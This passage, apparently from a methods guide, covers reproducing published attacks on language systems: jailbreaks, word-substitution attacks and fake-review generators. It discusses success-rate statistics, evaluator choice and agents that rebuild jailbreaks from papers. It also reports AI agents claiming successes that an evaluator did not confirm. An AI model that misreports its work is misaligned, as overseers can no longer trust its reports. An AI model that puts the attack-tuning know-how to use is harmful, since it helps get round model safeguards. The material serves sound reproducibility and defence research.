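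Very large tests create the opposite problem. On 249,612 reviews, the sampling error of the 58.37% recall is about 0.2 points, so a copy with a recall of 57% would differ significantly from the original. But retraining the original model with a new random seed might have changed its recall by as much. This sampling error accounts only for the choice of test reviews. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (2023) divides the variance of repeated scores into a part due to differences between test sentences and a part due to settings, random choices in training and unexplained causes. On one scale that it cites, an evaluation has poor reliability if the first part is below half of the total and excellent reliability if it is above 90%. Rebuilders can't retrain the original, but they can train their copy several times and measure how much its scores vary.

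### Quantified reproducibility assessment

Belz, Popović and Mille (2022), in *Quantified Reproducibility Assessment of NLP Results*, replace the verdict of success or failure with a number that expresses how closely repeated measurements agree. The assessor identifies the system and the measure, records the conditions of each measurement, collects the scores and computes

\[
CV^* = 100\left(1 + \frac{1}{4n}\right)\frac{s^*}{|m|} ,
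\]

where \(n\) is the number of scores, including the original, \(m\) is their mean and \(s^*\) is their standard deviation after a correction for small samples. Lower values mean closer agreement, and zero means identical scores.

For the scores 80 and 70, the mean is 75 and the ordinary standard deviation is 7.07. The correction for two scores divides this by 0.798, which gives 8.86. The result is

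\[
CV^* = 100 \times 1.125 \times \frac{8.86}{75} \approx 13.3 .
\]

With only two scores, \(CV^*\) is almost exactly the difference between them as a percentage of their mean. The formula is more useful when there are more attempts to compare. If a third team rebuilt the attack and scored 78, \(CV^*\) would fall to 8.5.

The threshold for a good value depends on how much the experiments have in common. In *QRA++*, an extension of the method, Belz (2025) suggests values below about 1 for automatic measures and below about 12 for human judgements. These levels apply when both teams score the same outputs under the same conditions, but a rebuilt attack produces new outputs. In the 2022 study, Belz, Popović and Mille compared scores for two text-simplification programs using BLEU, a measure of word overlap with reference texts. Different scoring scripts applied to the same outputs gave \(CV^*\)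 values of 0.8 and 1.3. When teams reran the original code to produce new outputs and scored them with the same script, the values rose to 2.2 and 6.6. A reimplementation is unlikely to achieve lower values than rerunning the original code.

The method has two weaknesses for attack success rates. It ignores the number of test items, so success rates of 80% and 70% give a \(CV^*\) of 13.3 whether the teams tested 50 items or 50,000. The result also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. The corresponding failure rates, 20% and 30%, give a \(CV^*\) of about 40. Anyone who uses the method should therefore report the intervals alongside \(CV^*\) and say whether they used success or failure rates.

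The recorded conditions matter as much as the score. In the essay-grading case, the scores of the original and the rewritten program have a \(CV^*\) of 0.8, while the original score and one of the low reruns have a \(CV^*\) of 6.5. Only the list of conditions shows that the closer pair differed in both code and test data. Belz's 2021 paper recommends first measuring how much scores vary when all conditions stay the same, to show how much variation any change of conditions adds.

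*QRA++* also covers results other than single scores. For a set of scores, such as a classifier's recall at ten temperatures, it uses correlation. For claims that one system beats another, it calculates the share of system pairs that have the same order in both experiments. This measure often suits a rebuilt baseline best, since the baseline may miss the published success rate by several points and still rank correctly among rival attacks. Other fields have begun to adopt the method, and *RecourseBench* uses \(CV^*\) instead of a pass-or-fail threshold.

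### Inferring settings from published text

Published samples may contain evidence about settings that the scores do not. In *Reverse Engineering Configurations of Neural Text Generation Models*, Tay, Bahri and colleagues (2020) tested whether a classifier could identify the settings used to generate a text from the text alone. They used Grover, a model that writes news articles, and a collection of about 90,000 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For each configuration, they generated as many articles as the collection contained, then trained five types of classifier to tell the configurations apart.

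They varied the model's size, the amount of real text it received as an opening, and two limits on its choice of words, top-k and top-p sampling. Top-k sampling allows only the \(k\) most likely words at each step, while top-p sampling allows the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least \(p\).

| Settings to tell apart | Best accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| \(p\) = 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 | 55.4% | 33.3% |
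| \(p\) = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 | 70.2% | 33.3% |
| five values of \(p\), 0.75 to 0.95 | 59.7% | 20% |
| \(k\) = 10, 20, 30 | 56.1% | 33.3% |
| \(k\) = 10, 30, 50 | 63.9% | 33.3% |
| five values of \(k\), 10 to 50 | 40.5% | 20% |
| opening of 10, 50 or 100 tokens | 45.7% | 33.3% |
| opening of 10, 20 or 30 tokens | 35.1% | 33.3% |
| five opening lengths, 10 to 50 tokens | 24.0% | 20% |
| three model sizes | 43.7% | 33.3% |

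Sampling limits leave clear traces in the text, especially when the candidate values are far apart. Model size leaves weaker traces, and small differences in the opening leave almost none. Classifiers that ignored word order did nearly as well as those that used it, so most of the evidence is in which words appear.

These accuracies are for single texts, and a rebuilder may have several from the same configuration. If a classifier is right 55% of the time, and its errors are independent and evenly split between two other settings, a vote over twenty texts would pick the right setting roughly nine times in ten. Getting suitable training data is harder. Tay and colleagues trained their classifiers on labelled output from the model they were investigating, but a rebuilder without the original attack generator can train only on output from a copy. The classifier may then mistake a flaw in the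 copy for a difference in settings. It also has to pick from a list of candidates, even if the true setting is not among them. Tay and colleagues did not test temperature.

Later work estimates temperature directly. Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, runs a finished text through a language model and looks for the temperature that makes the text most probable. This is the value \(\hat T\) at which the scores of the words that actually occur add up to what the model would expect:

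\[
\sum_t o_t(x_t) = \sum_t \sum_k o_t(k)\,P_{\hat T}(k \mid t) .
\]

Here \(o_t(k)\) is the model's score for word \(k\) at step \(t\), and \(x_t\) is the word in the text. If a model always chooses among three options with scores 2, 1 and 0, the expected score of its choice is 1.58 at temperature 1 and 1.85 at temperature 0.5. If the chosen options have an average score of 1.75, the estimated temperature is about 0.66.

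Mikhaylovskiy generated ten texts of 200 tokens at each of 25 temperatures with a range of small and medium-sized models. When the same model wrote and assessed the text, most temperature estimates were close to the true value, except at the extremes. At very low temperatures, the model produces the same text whatever the exact setting, so it is impossible to infer the setting from the text. When one model assessed another's text, the results ranged from good, mostly within a family of similar models, to no correlation.

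A rebuilder has only the second option, using the copy to assess the original's text. Yao and colleagues label their printed samples with the temperature, so this could also test a copy of the 2017 generator. If the estimate came out at 1.0 for samples generated at temperature 0.7, the copy's probabilities would probably differ from the original's. However, the samples are few and short, and the swapped food words would raise the estimate, so only a large discrepancy would be informative.

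Replicators can learn more about the settings if the original system still answers queries, as it may when an attack runs on a commercial language model, but not if the generator is kept offline. In *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*, Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues (2023) repeatedly asked models for a word from a large set of roughly equally likely ones and counted how many different words came back. Their estimates of \(k\), for true values between 1 and 500, were off by 0.9 to 2.3 on average, depending on the model. Estimating \(p\) requires a reference model with known probabilities, and a poorly matched one made the estimates worse. Some settings are impossible to tell apart, such as \(k = 1\) and \(p = 0\), which both make the system always pick the most likely word.

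### Matching the number or making the attack as strong as possible

Researchers rebuilding an attack may have reason to disregard the reported score. Authors usually publish an attack at its best, as Yao and colleagues did when they chose their configuration, but newer software or more careful tuning may improve on that result. Real attackers have no reason to stop at the published score, so a rebuilder who does may underestimate what the attack can do.

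This argument is convincing for tests of a defence, because a defence that works against a copy tuned to a 60% success rate may fail against an attacker who gets the same method to 75%. It also applies to baselines in papers that propose a new attack. Researchers will have tuned their own method, so a baseline tuned only to match its published success rate would make the improvement look larger than it is. Both methods should get the same tuning effort, on data separate from the final test items.

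However, the strongest setting depends on the target. The 2017 generator did best against the style classifier at temperature 1.0, the highest that Yao and colleagues tried, but did slightly better against human readers at 0.7. A team that tunes against one evaluator and reports results from another may end up with a weaker attack than it thinks.

A team checking whether the original claim was correct should keep the stated settings fixed instead of tuning for strength, and report any gap in the results even if it could easily close it. A copy that reaches 80% after extensive changes doesn't confirm that the published method reached 80% as described. Training data for a detector needs a different approach, because the detector has to handle whatever settings an attacker chooses. Yao and colleagues found that their detector, when trained on reviews generated at one temperature, also worked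 on reviews from lower temperatures but often failed on those from much higher ones. Training data for such a detector should therefore include examples generated at high temperatures, whether or not they reproduce any published score.

A team with enough computing time can run the reimplemented attack twice and report both results. The run with the published settings can be compared with the original paper, and the run with settings tuned for strength is the fairer baseline for evaluating a new attack or defence.

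## Experiments on rebuilding attacks with and without the authors' code

A team that has only the paper has to guess whatever the paper omits. To measure how much the guesses affect the result, researchers can rebuild the same attack twice, once from the paper alone and once with the authors' code, and compare both copies with the published result. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this for five attacks, as part of a project in which AI agents rebuilt 30 published jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a text attack that gets a chat model to comply with requests it should refuse. The agents could consult the authors' code for 22 of the 30 attacks and had only the paper for the other eight.

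Usable code can be missing for reasons other than fear of misuse, since many authors never release any. Authors who fear misuse may also leave prompts or parameters out of the paper. The eight attacks may therefore have been easier to rebuild than attacks whose authors deliberately withheld their code.

### Planner, coder and auditor

Fang and colleagues divided the work among three language models. The planner, Gemini 3 Pro, reads the paper and writes a specification that lists the attack's steps, prompts, parameters and default values. The coder, Claude Sonnet 4.5, turns the specification into a program and tests it until it runs. The auditor, GPT-5.1 Codex, checks the program line by line against the specification without running it, and sends back a list of deviations. The coder revises the program, and the two repeat this until the auditor finds nothing missing or changed, or until they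 reach a fixed limit on rounds.

The process took an average of 28 minutes per attack and ranged from 3 to 96 minutes. It was quick partly because Fang and colleagues had written a shared library for tasks common to all the attacks, such as sending messages to the target model and recording the replies. On average, the library supplied 82.5% of the code an attack needed. A team without such a library has more code to write and more opportunities to make mistakes.

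The auditor follows the specification and consults the authors' code only where the specification is unclear. If the planner misreads the paper, the auditor will therefore approve a program that repeats the error. Fang and colleagues tested how much each role matters by changing or removing one model at a time on three attacks. Replacing the planner with another model, Kimi-K2.5, lowered the success rate of the most complex attack from 100% to 46%. Removing the planner lowered it only to 94%, probably because the coder could still consult the authors' code. Each figure comes from a single run, but the 48-point difference between these two results is too large to attribute to chance.

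Fang and colleagues tested each finished program under matched settings. They chose one result from each paper's main table, preferring OpenAI's most recent GPT model when the paper covered several target models. They kept the original evaluator where feasible.

### A small average gap

The mean reproduction gap over the 30 attacks was +0.26 points. Individual gaps ranged from −16 to +20, so the average is small mostly because high and low results cancelled out. The mean absolute gap, which ignores the sign, was 5.7 points. Eighteen copies came within five points of the published rate. Six missed it by more than ten, and four of those were too high.

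Three of the gaps that Fang and colleagues report do not match the success rates printed beside them. Recalculating all 30 gaps from the success rates leaves the mean at +0.26 and raises the mean absolute gap to 5.9. The figures below use the recalculated gaps.

Chance may explain many of the smaller gaps. Seventeen of the 30 reproduced rates are even-numbered whole percentages, which suggests that many of the tests used 50 requests. In a test of that size, a single gap of five or ten points is weak evidence of whether the copy is faithful. Averages over many attacks are more reliable.

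| | Paper only | Paper and code | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Mean reported success rate | 90.0% | 81.8% | 84.0% |
| Mean reproduced success rate | 85.6% | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Mean gap, in points | −4.5 | +2.0 | +0.3 |
| Mean absolute gap, in points | 5.2 | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| Copies above / equal to / below the reported rate | 2 / 0 / 6 | 12 / 2 / 8 | 14 / 2 / 14 |

On average, the copies built from the paper alone fell 4.5 points short of the published rates, while those built with code exceeded them by 2.0 points. This 6.5-point difference may not be due entirely to the missing code, because Fang and colleagues did not assign attacks to the two groups at random. Attacks went into the first group because they had no usable code, and they may differ from the rest in other ways.

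In the table, the two groups of copies had similar success rates, 85.6% and 83.8%, but the papers without code had reported higher ones. A copy of an attack with a reported rate of 96% can exceed that rate by at most four points but can fall short by far more, so attacks with very high reported rates will tend to have negative gaps. Among attacks with a reported rate of at least 85%, the mean gap is −5.4 points for the seven without code and −1.1 for the twelve with code. This restriction reduces the difference between the groups from 6.4 points to 4.3, and with so few attacks it could be due to chance. Some of the papers without code may also have reported rates that were too high, in which case even a perfect copy would fall short.

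The mean absolute gap between the rebuilt attacks' results and the published results was slightly larger with access to the code than without it.

### Five attacks rebuilt both ways

The agents rebuilt the same five attacks with and without the code, so the direct comparison avoids the problem of unlike groups. The copies built from the paper alone succeeded on 66.5% of requests on average, and the code raised this by about 20 points, to 86.3%. Both sets of copies missed the original papers' mean of 77.0% by about the same amount, 10.5 points too low without code and 9.3 too high with it.

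The gain from having the code varied widely between the five attacks, and two of them account for about four fifths of the total gain. On the attack that gained most, the success rate rose by 48.6 points, from about half the requests to all of them, which matches the published result. For each of the other four, the copy built without code came closer to the published success rate than the copy built with code. The rates without code were calculated by subtracting each gain from the success rate in the main table.

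Fang and colleagues chose some of the five attacks because their copies had exceeded the published rate by the widest margins. This helps explain why the copies built with code came out 9.3 points above the published rate for these five but only 2.0 points above it for all 22. The selection may also inflate the gain from having the code, since a lucky test run would have raised the result with code and made an attack more likely to be chosen. But luck alone can't explain gains of 35 and 49 points.

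All five attacks had public code, which the language models could have seen in training, so the copies built without code may also have benefited from it. An agent rebuilding an attack whose code had never been public would not have this advantage, so missing code could matter more than this experiment suggests.

### What the papers left out

Fang and colleagues attribute most of the gain to implementation details, since the papers described the main idea of each attack well enough. The code supplied default values missing from the papers, rules for when to retry after a failed attempt, and exact format requirements for messages and replies. Simple attacks that rely on a fixed template gained about five points. The largest gains came from attacks that need a lot of supporting code, where many small choices can go wrong.

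The largest shortfall among the 30 attacks, 16 points, was in a copy built with the authors' code, even though a second review found that its central logic already matched the original. Fang and colleagues suspect differences in message formatting and in the default limit on reply length. These settings may be in the software that connects the attack to the target model, so neither a paper nor a code release is likely to record them.

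Fang and colleagues also compared four copies with the original code by hand, scoring each out of 16. All four passed, with scores from 12 to 16. One scored 15 although its success rate was 9.5 percentage points below the published rate, and another scored 13 with a success rate 13.5 percentage points above. The success rate alone therefore doesn't show how closely a copy follows the original. Comparing by hand requires the authors' code, so nobody can do it for the eight copies built from the paper alone.

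### One-sided corrections and changed conditions

When a copy's success rate was more than 10 points below the published rate, Fang and colleagues had another agent, Claude Code, search the copy more deeply for errors. They then repeated the test and kept the revised program if its success rate was at least as high as before. They did not do this for copies that exceeded the published rate by 10 points, although those were just as far from the original result.

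Six attacks went through this extra step, and five improved. Fang and colleagues report that the mean gap of the six shrank from −16.2 to −7.6 points, but the rates in their main table give −5.7 for the second figure. Without the extra step, the mean gap over all 30 attacks would have been between −1.5 and −1.8 points instead of +0.26. The step probably fixed real mistakes, but keeping the higher of two results also favors results that were higher by chance.

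Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o to evaluate three attacks that the original papers had evaluated with humans. Evaluators often disagree about whether an attack has succeeded, so part of the gap for these attacks may come from the scoring. All three are in the group without code, but the change of evaluator doesn't explain why that group fell short, because the three have a mean gap of −2.7 points and the group's other five attacks have a mean gap of −5.5.

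The target models are another source of uncertainty. All 30 tests ran on vendor-hosted commercial models, 29 of them on OpenAI's. A vendor can change a hosted model, or the filters around it, without changing its name. If OpenAI made a model more resistant after the original experiment, a faithful copy of the attack would now score lower than the paper reported. Fang and colleagues could have estimated this effect by rerunning the original code on the same day as the copies, but their agents read that code without running it.

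These weaknesses make the +0.26 a poor summary of accuracy. Still, agents working from a paper alone could usually produce a strong attack in under an hour, which is relevant to how much protection withholding code can give. The eight copies succeeded on 75% to 96% of requests, which may be enough for testing a defence.

### Papers outside security research

Agents do much worse when they have to rebuild machine-learning research in general. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave them 20 papers from a leading conference and asked them to write all the code and run the experiments from scratch. The papers' authors helped to divide the work into 8,316 separately graded items. The best agent earned 21.0% of the marks. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 29.5% for OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5.5, and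 33.7% for its own system, which keeps its plans and test results in shared files. The later study used a newer grading model, so part of the rise could come from the grading. For comparison, people with doctorates in machine learning had earned 41% in 48 hours on a subset of the papers.

Some published scores come from PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version of the test in which the grader reads the code but nobody runs it. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) explains that this version omits the check on results. A high score on it is therefore no evidence that the rebuilt method works.

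The jailbreaks were probably easier to rebuild because they needed little new code and no model training. The eight programs written from the paper alone had between 159 and 499 lines and sent text to an existing model, and the shared library provided the remaining code. Many of the PaperBench papers require an agent to prepare data, train models and compare several methods, and a mistake at any stage affects the final result. The fake-review generator of 2017 falls in between, since its program is short but its network needs three days of training.

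Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, directly studied the effect of missing code. They chose 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference, and decided in advance which result to reproduce from each and how much error to permit. They sorted the papers by what their authors had released and gave each paper to four agents.

| What the authors released | Papers | Reproduced by the best agent |
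|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% |
| No code | 33 | 15% |

As with the jailbreaks, the groups contain different papers, so the decline may have causes other than the missing code. But all four agents did worst on the papers without code, which makes it more likely that the missing code had an effect. The models' training data may also have included some of the released code, which would make the papers with code look easier than they are.

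Agents often gave up or declared success too early. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of the available computing time. In 63 of the 400 attempts, the agent wrote the method but never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers, and 38 of those attempts were on papers without code. When successful agents had to rebuild part of a method, they tested that part against another number in the paper before running the main experiment. Agents claimed 128 successes, but the evaluator, a separate language model that inspected their logs and outputs, confirmed 73 in all.

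Salunkhe and colleagues left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost, so the strongest agents might do better than those tested. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) warns that most published scores for such tasks come from older models and are a poor guide to newer ones. On a set of machine-learning competitions, for instance, the best score rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026.

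*PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a test by the company UniPat AI, includes 93 tasks from fields such as optics, chemistry and robotics. It tested ten systems, including some of the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The best average score was 59.1%, but no system fully reproduced more than 13 of the 93 results. Agents got much of the work right but usually failed to reach the published result. The same pattern appears in *PRBench* (2026), where the best agent scored 34% on 30 physics tasks and none reproduced a paper from start to finish.

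None of these tests focuses on text attacks. The closest evidence comes from *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), where papers on language processing and language models were the hardest for every standard agent, and those on classical machine learning and statistics were the easiest. Each agent had only an hour and one graphics processor, which would have been especially limiting for work with large language models.

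Code also helps people reproduce studies. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce 22 highly cited AI studies. They succeeded at least partly with 86% of those that shared code and data, and with 33% of those that shared only data. From the totals, these appear to be six of seven studies and five of fifteen. The researchers stopped after 40 hours per study and ran out of time in most of the failures without code, so some of those studies might have been reproducible with more work.

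The most common problem, which Gundersen and colleagues met 12 times, was an ambiguous description of how the method or experiment was implemented. Poorly documented or incomplete code was less of an obstacle, because the team could usually work out what it did. In a larger effort in 2019, Raff reproduced 162 of 255 machine-learning papers (64%) without using the authors' code. Missing code thus makes reproduction slower and less certain, but skilled people often manage without it.

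### When the released code is not the original code

All these comparisons assume that the released code produced the published results. A dispute over Sabre, a method for defending image classifiers, shows that this assumption can be wrong. The Sabre paper appeared at a leading security conference in 2024, with public code. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, fixed an error in that code by changing one line, after which the defence failed against every attack. The authors responded with three successive new versions, and Carlini defeated each with a similarly small change.

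The authors also contradicted themselves about which version they had used. The second and third versions rounded the input values. According to Carlini, the authors called this step a necessary part of the defence that they had accidentally left out of the first release. They then removed it from the fourth version and said that this version accurately reflected the original experiments. Carlini ran the fourth version with the paper's standard attack and measured 100% accuracy, where the paper had reported 93%. He concluded that this version could not have produced the published results either. His account relies partly on private correspondence and gives only one side of the dispute, but anyone with the code can repeat the measurement.

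Smaller discrepancies also occur without any dispute. For seven of the 100 papers they tested, Salunkhe and colleagues found that a setting in the released files differed from the one in the paper. The auditor in the jailbreak project treats the authors' code as the best guide wherever the specification is unclear. If the authors had improved their code after publication, the copy would include the improvements, which alone could raise its success rate above the published one. A team that has the code should therefore rerun it before using it as a reference, and record which version it used.

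The Sabre paper also contains a faulty rebuild of an older method. It compares its defence with adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to resist attacks by training it on attacked images. On a standard set of handwritten digits, attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time against the paper's version of adversarial training, compared with about 11% against a correct implementation. The error made Sabre look like a much greater improvement than it was. Carlini recognised it because he knew the correct figure, but the authors could have caught it by calculating the reproduction gap for their baseline, which was about 60 points.

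## Experiments that score the same attack in different ways

If a team rebuilding an attack defines success more strictly than the original team did, even a faithful copy can fall short of the published success rate. A looser definition can let a poor copy match it. Word-substitution attacks show this well because a rebuilder can vary the rules for an acceptable synonym one at a time.

### Copies in the TextAttack toolkit

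TextFooler is one of the 16 attacks in the TextAttack toolkit. Its goal is to make the classifier output any wrong label. Its transformation, the toolkit's term for the permitted changes, proposes synonyms for a word, and its constraints reject those that change the meaning too much or belong to a different part of speech. The search replaces words one at a time, starting with the most important. The attack succeeds on a text if it finds a version that meets the goal and every constraint, so looser constraints can raise the success rate even if the search stays the same.

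Morris and colleagues compared five of their 16 copies of published attacks with the published success rates, in 18 combinations of attack, target model and dataset. The copies scored higher than the published rates in 14 combinations, lower in three and the same in one. On average they scored 3.2 points higher, and the mean absolute gap was 6.8 points. The comparison leaves out the other 11 copies and does not separate attacks with public code from those without, so it does not show how much missing code matters.

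| Attack | Target model and data | Reported | Copy | Known difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeneticAttack | LSTM, film reviews | 97.0% | 73.0% | stricter language constraints |
| BAE | LSTM, film reviews | 73.2% | 88.8% | target model easier to fool |
| PSO | BERT, sentence pairs | 78.9% | 91.8% | more synonyms to choose from |
| TextFooler | BERT, film reviews | 85.0% | 100.0% | none given |
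| TextFooler | BERT, sentence pairs | 95.5% | 96.3% | none given |

BERT is a pretrained language model that researchers adapt to classification. For the sentence pairs, it predicts whether the second sentence follows from the first.

The three known differences were deliberate or foreseeable. The copy of GeneticAttack, for example, follows a faster later version that accepts fewer replacements. The film-review tests used only 100 reviews because some attacks would have needed more than four days for 1,000. Even with that small sample, the 95% interval for the 73% ends at about 81%, well below 97%. The explanation for BAE covers only the LSTM models. Its copy also scored 10 and 13 points too high on two BERT models, which Morris and colleagues do not explain.

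On sentence pairs, the copy of TextFooler has almost the same success rate as the original but changes only 7.2% of the words, compared with 18.5% in the original. PSO shows a similar drop on the same data, from 11.7% to 6.2%. Perhaps the toolkit calculates the percentage from the words in both sentences, while the papers counted only the sentence that the attack may alter. If not, the copy of TextFooler reaches almost the same success rate with quite different texts.

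### When a word swap is a valid success

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined texts altered by TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two attacks whose designers claimed that the changes preserve meaning and grammar. They asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that a text had kept its meaning. TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, both below the researchers' proposed minimum of 4 ("agree").

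A grammar checker found more errors after the attack than before it in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Morris and colleagues give 38% for the two together, but the pooled share may be higher. An average of 38% would require about two thirds of the texts to come from GeneticAttack, which ran on one dataset while TextFooler ran on three. People could also tell TextFooler's sentences from real ones 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), which evaluated several attacks, found that most of them fooled the classifier but often produced unnatural text and did not properly preserve the original label. Preserving the label matters because if a change turns a positive review into a negative one, a classifier that labels it negative is correct.

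Both attacks use cosine similarity to limit changes in meaning. A model represents each word as a vector, and the similarity of two words is 1 if their vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. TextFooler requires a replacement word to have a similarity of at least 0.5 to the original, and GeneticAttack requires at least 0.75. Morris and colleagues used human ratings to find stricter thresholds for TextFooler, 0.9 for words and 0.98 for whole sentences. They also added the grammar checker but kept the search unchanged.

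The success rate on five datasets fell from between 85% and 95% to between 5% and 15%, a drop of 71 to 88 points depending on the dataset. Ratings for meaning rose to about 4 on the three datasets that people judged. Most of the drop in success came from the word threshold. With only that constraint removed, the attack succeeded on 53% to 87% of texts, whereas removing only the grammar checker raised the rate by less than two points. Someone who rebuilds the attack and has to guess the word threshold can therefore end up with a copy that seems very effective or one that seems nearly useless.

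The same experiments showed that TextFooler's published success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's because its constraints were looser, not because its search was better. Morris and colleagues ran both search methods with identical constraints on 1,000 short film reviews. With TextFooler's own constraints, GeneticAttack's search succeeded on 95.0% of the reviews and TextFooler's on 91.1%. With the strict constraints, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. TextFooler's search does need far fewer queries to the classifier, at 77 per text compared with more than 3,200 for GeneticAttack's.

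### A jailbreak that reproduced only in part

The definition of success matters for jailbreaks too. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, reported a 43% success rate for one variant of their attack and printed the opening of an answer that looked dangerous. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce the jailbreak by putting the same request to GPT-4 three times. The answers began much like the published one, but the full texts were vague and contained no useful information. Bowen, Emmons and colleagues (2024), members of the same team, later called the attack "at best only partially successful" in *How to evaluate jailbreak methods*. Yong and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply.

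This retest does not refute the 43%, because it examined only the one printed example, while the original rate covered 520 requests. Yong and colleagues' human annotators also counted an answer as a success if it engaged with the request on topic, so the vague answers might well have passed. The new answers may therefore have faithfully reproduced the original result. But they cast doubt on the claim in the 2023 paper's abstract that the model gave users "actionable items", since on-topic engagement is a much weaker standard.

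Souly and colleagues responded by building their own evaluator, StrongREJECT. A language model notes whether the answer is a refusal (\(r = 1\)) or not (\(r = 0\)) and rates how specific (\(s\)) and how convincing (\(c\)) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

\[
(1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8},
\]

which runs from 0 to 1. They compared it with seven other evaluators on 1,361 answers that five people had each rated. A simple search for refusal phrases overestimated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT and a purpose-trained classifier called HarmBench each overestimated it by about 0.01. The phrase search also tended to rank the attacks in the wrong order, with a rank correlation of −0.39 with human judgement. It would be a poor choice even for a team that only wants to know which of two attacks is stronger.

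Part of the explanation is that attacks can make a model's answers worse. Souly and colleagues tested 37 attacks on a model without safety training and, separately, on harmless exam questions. The attacks that most often avoided a refusal also tended to produce the worst answers. GPT-4o normally answered 75% of the exam questions correctly, but fewer than 15% under some attacks.

Bowen and colleagues add that many attacks with reported success rates near 100% scored below 0.2 in their tests. A StrongREJECT average measures how good the answers are, while a success rate measures how often an attack gets one, so the difference is not a failure to reproduce the original results. The target models also differed from those in many of the original papers.

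### Eight attacks and three evaluators

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much the choice of evaluator alone can change an attack's success rate. They ran eight attacks on three small open models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 harmful requests for each. The first evaluator, keyword matching, counts an answer as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of answers. The third is a larger language model, Qwen3-30B, that follows the StrongREJECT instructions and counts scores above 0.5 as successes.

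The table gives each attack's success rate over the 150 combinations of request and model, calculated from the rates that Nguyen and colleagues report for each model.

| Attack family | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
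| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| In-context attack | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

The family of low-resource language attacks, which Souly and colleagues had retested, ranks first under keyword matching and last under the Qwen3 evaluator. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's answers to these attacks and found that 31 merely restated the request. Keyword matching counts such answers as successes because they contain no refusal phrase.

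The evaluators differ in more than strictness, so no constant correction could convert one evaluator's rates into another's. The classifier gave DeepInception no successes, while the Qwen3 evaluator gave it 56. On Vicuna, persuasive prompts scored 92% by keyword and 100% by Qwen3, presumably because some answers included a refusal phrase but still helped.

Nguyen and colleagues adapted the attacks to their own models and computing resources, and did not aim to reproduce the original papers' scores. They ran the whole experiment once and do not claim that any difference is statistically significant. They also did not validate the Qwen3 evaluator against human labels, and two of the attacks use the same Qwen3 model to write or select prompts. The true rate may therefore differ from 2.7%. But sampling error cannot explain a 93-point difference over the same 150 cases, and the reading of Vicuna's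 answers supports the low figure more than the high one.

Two teams that name the same evaluator may still apply it differently. An answer rated 3 for both specificity and convincingness has a StrongREJECT score of exactly 0.5, which Nguyen and colleagues count as a failure. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses any score above 0 as its main criterion and 0.5 or more as a stricter one, so the same answer passes both. The score also depends on converting the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the thesis behind their study omits this step from its equation. Anyone who followed that equation literally would average the raw ratings, which are never below 1, and so count every answer that is not a refusal as a success.

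Naming the language model behind an evaluator is not enough either. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six evaluators, most of them built on the same model, and found that their agreement with human labels differed substantially. The evaluators that agreed most with those labels split the judgement into parts instead of asking for a single overall verdict.

### How repeated attempts raise the rate

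Many papers count a request as a success if any of several attempts works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability \(p\), the chance that all \(K\) attempts fail is \((1-p)^K\), so

\[
P(\text{at least one success in } K) = 1 - (1-p)^K .
\]

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 90 attempts succeeds is \(1 - 0.99^{90} \approx 0.60\). An attack scored this way would have a published success rate of 60%, but someone who rebuilt it perfectly and tried each request once would measure about 1%.

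A weaker copy can just as easily appear to match the original attack. An attack that succeeds on 20% of attempts needs about four attempts to reach a 60% chance of success, and one that succeeds on 5% needs about 18. If the original experiment allowed four attempts and the paper did not report it, a copy with a quarter of the original's success rate per attempt could match the published result by making 18.

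The formula overstates the gain when requests differ in difficulty, as real ones do. If half of the requests never succeed and the other half succeed 2% of the time, the average is still 1% per attempt, but 90 attempts succeed at least once on only 42% of requests. The four variants tested by Yong and colleagues succeeded on 53%, 43%, 29% and 16% of requests. If their successes were independent, at least one variant would succeed on 84% of requests, but the reported combined rate is 79%. The formula also does not fit attacks that use each failure to improve the next attempt.

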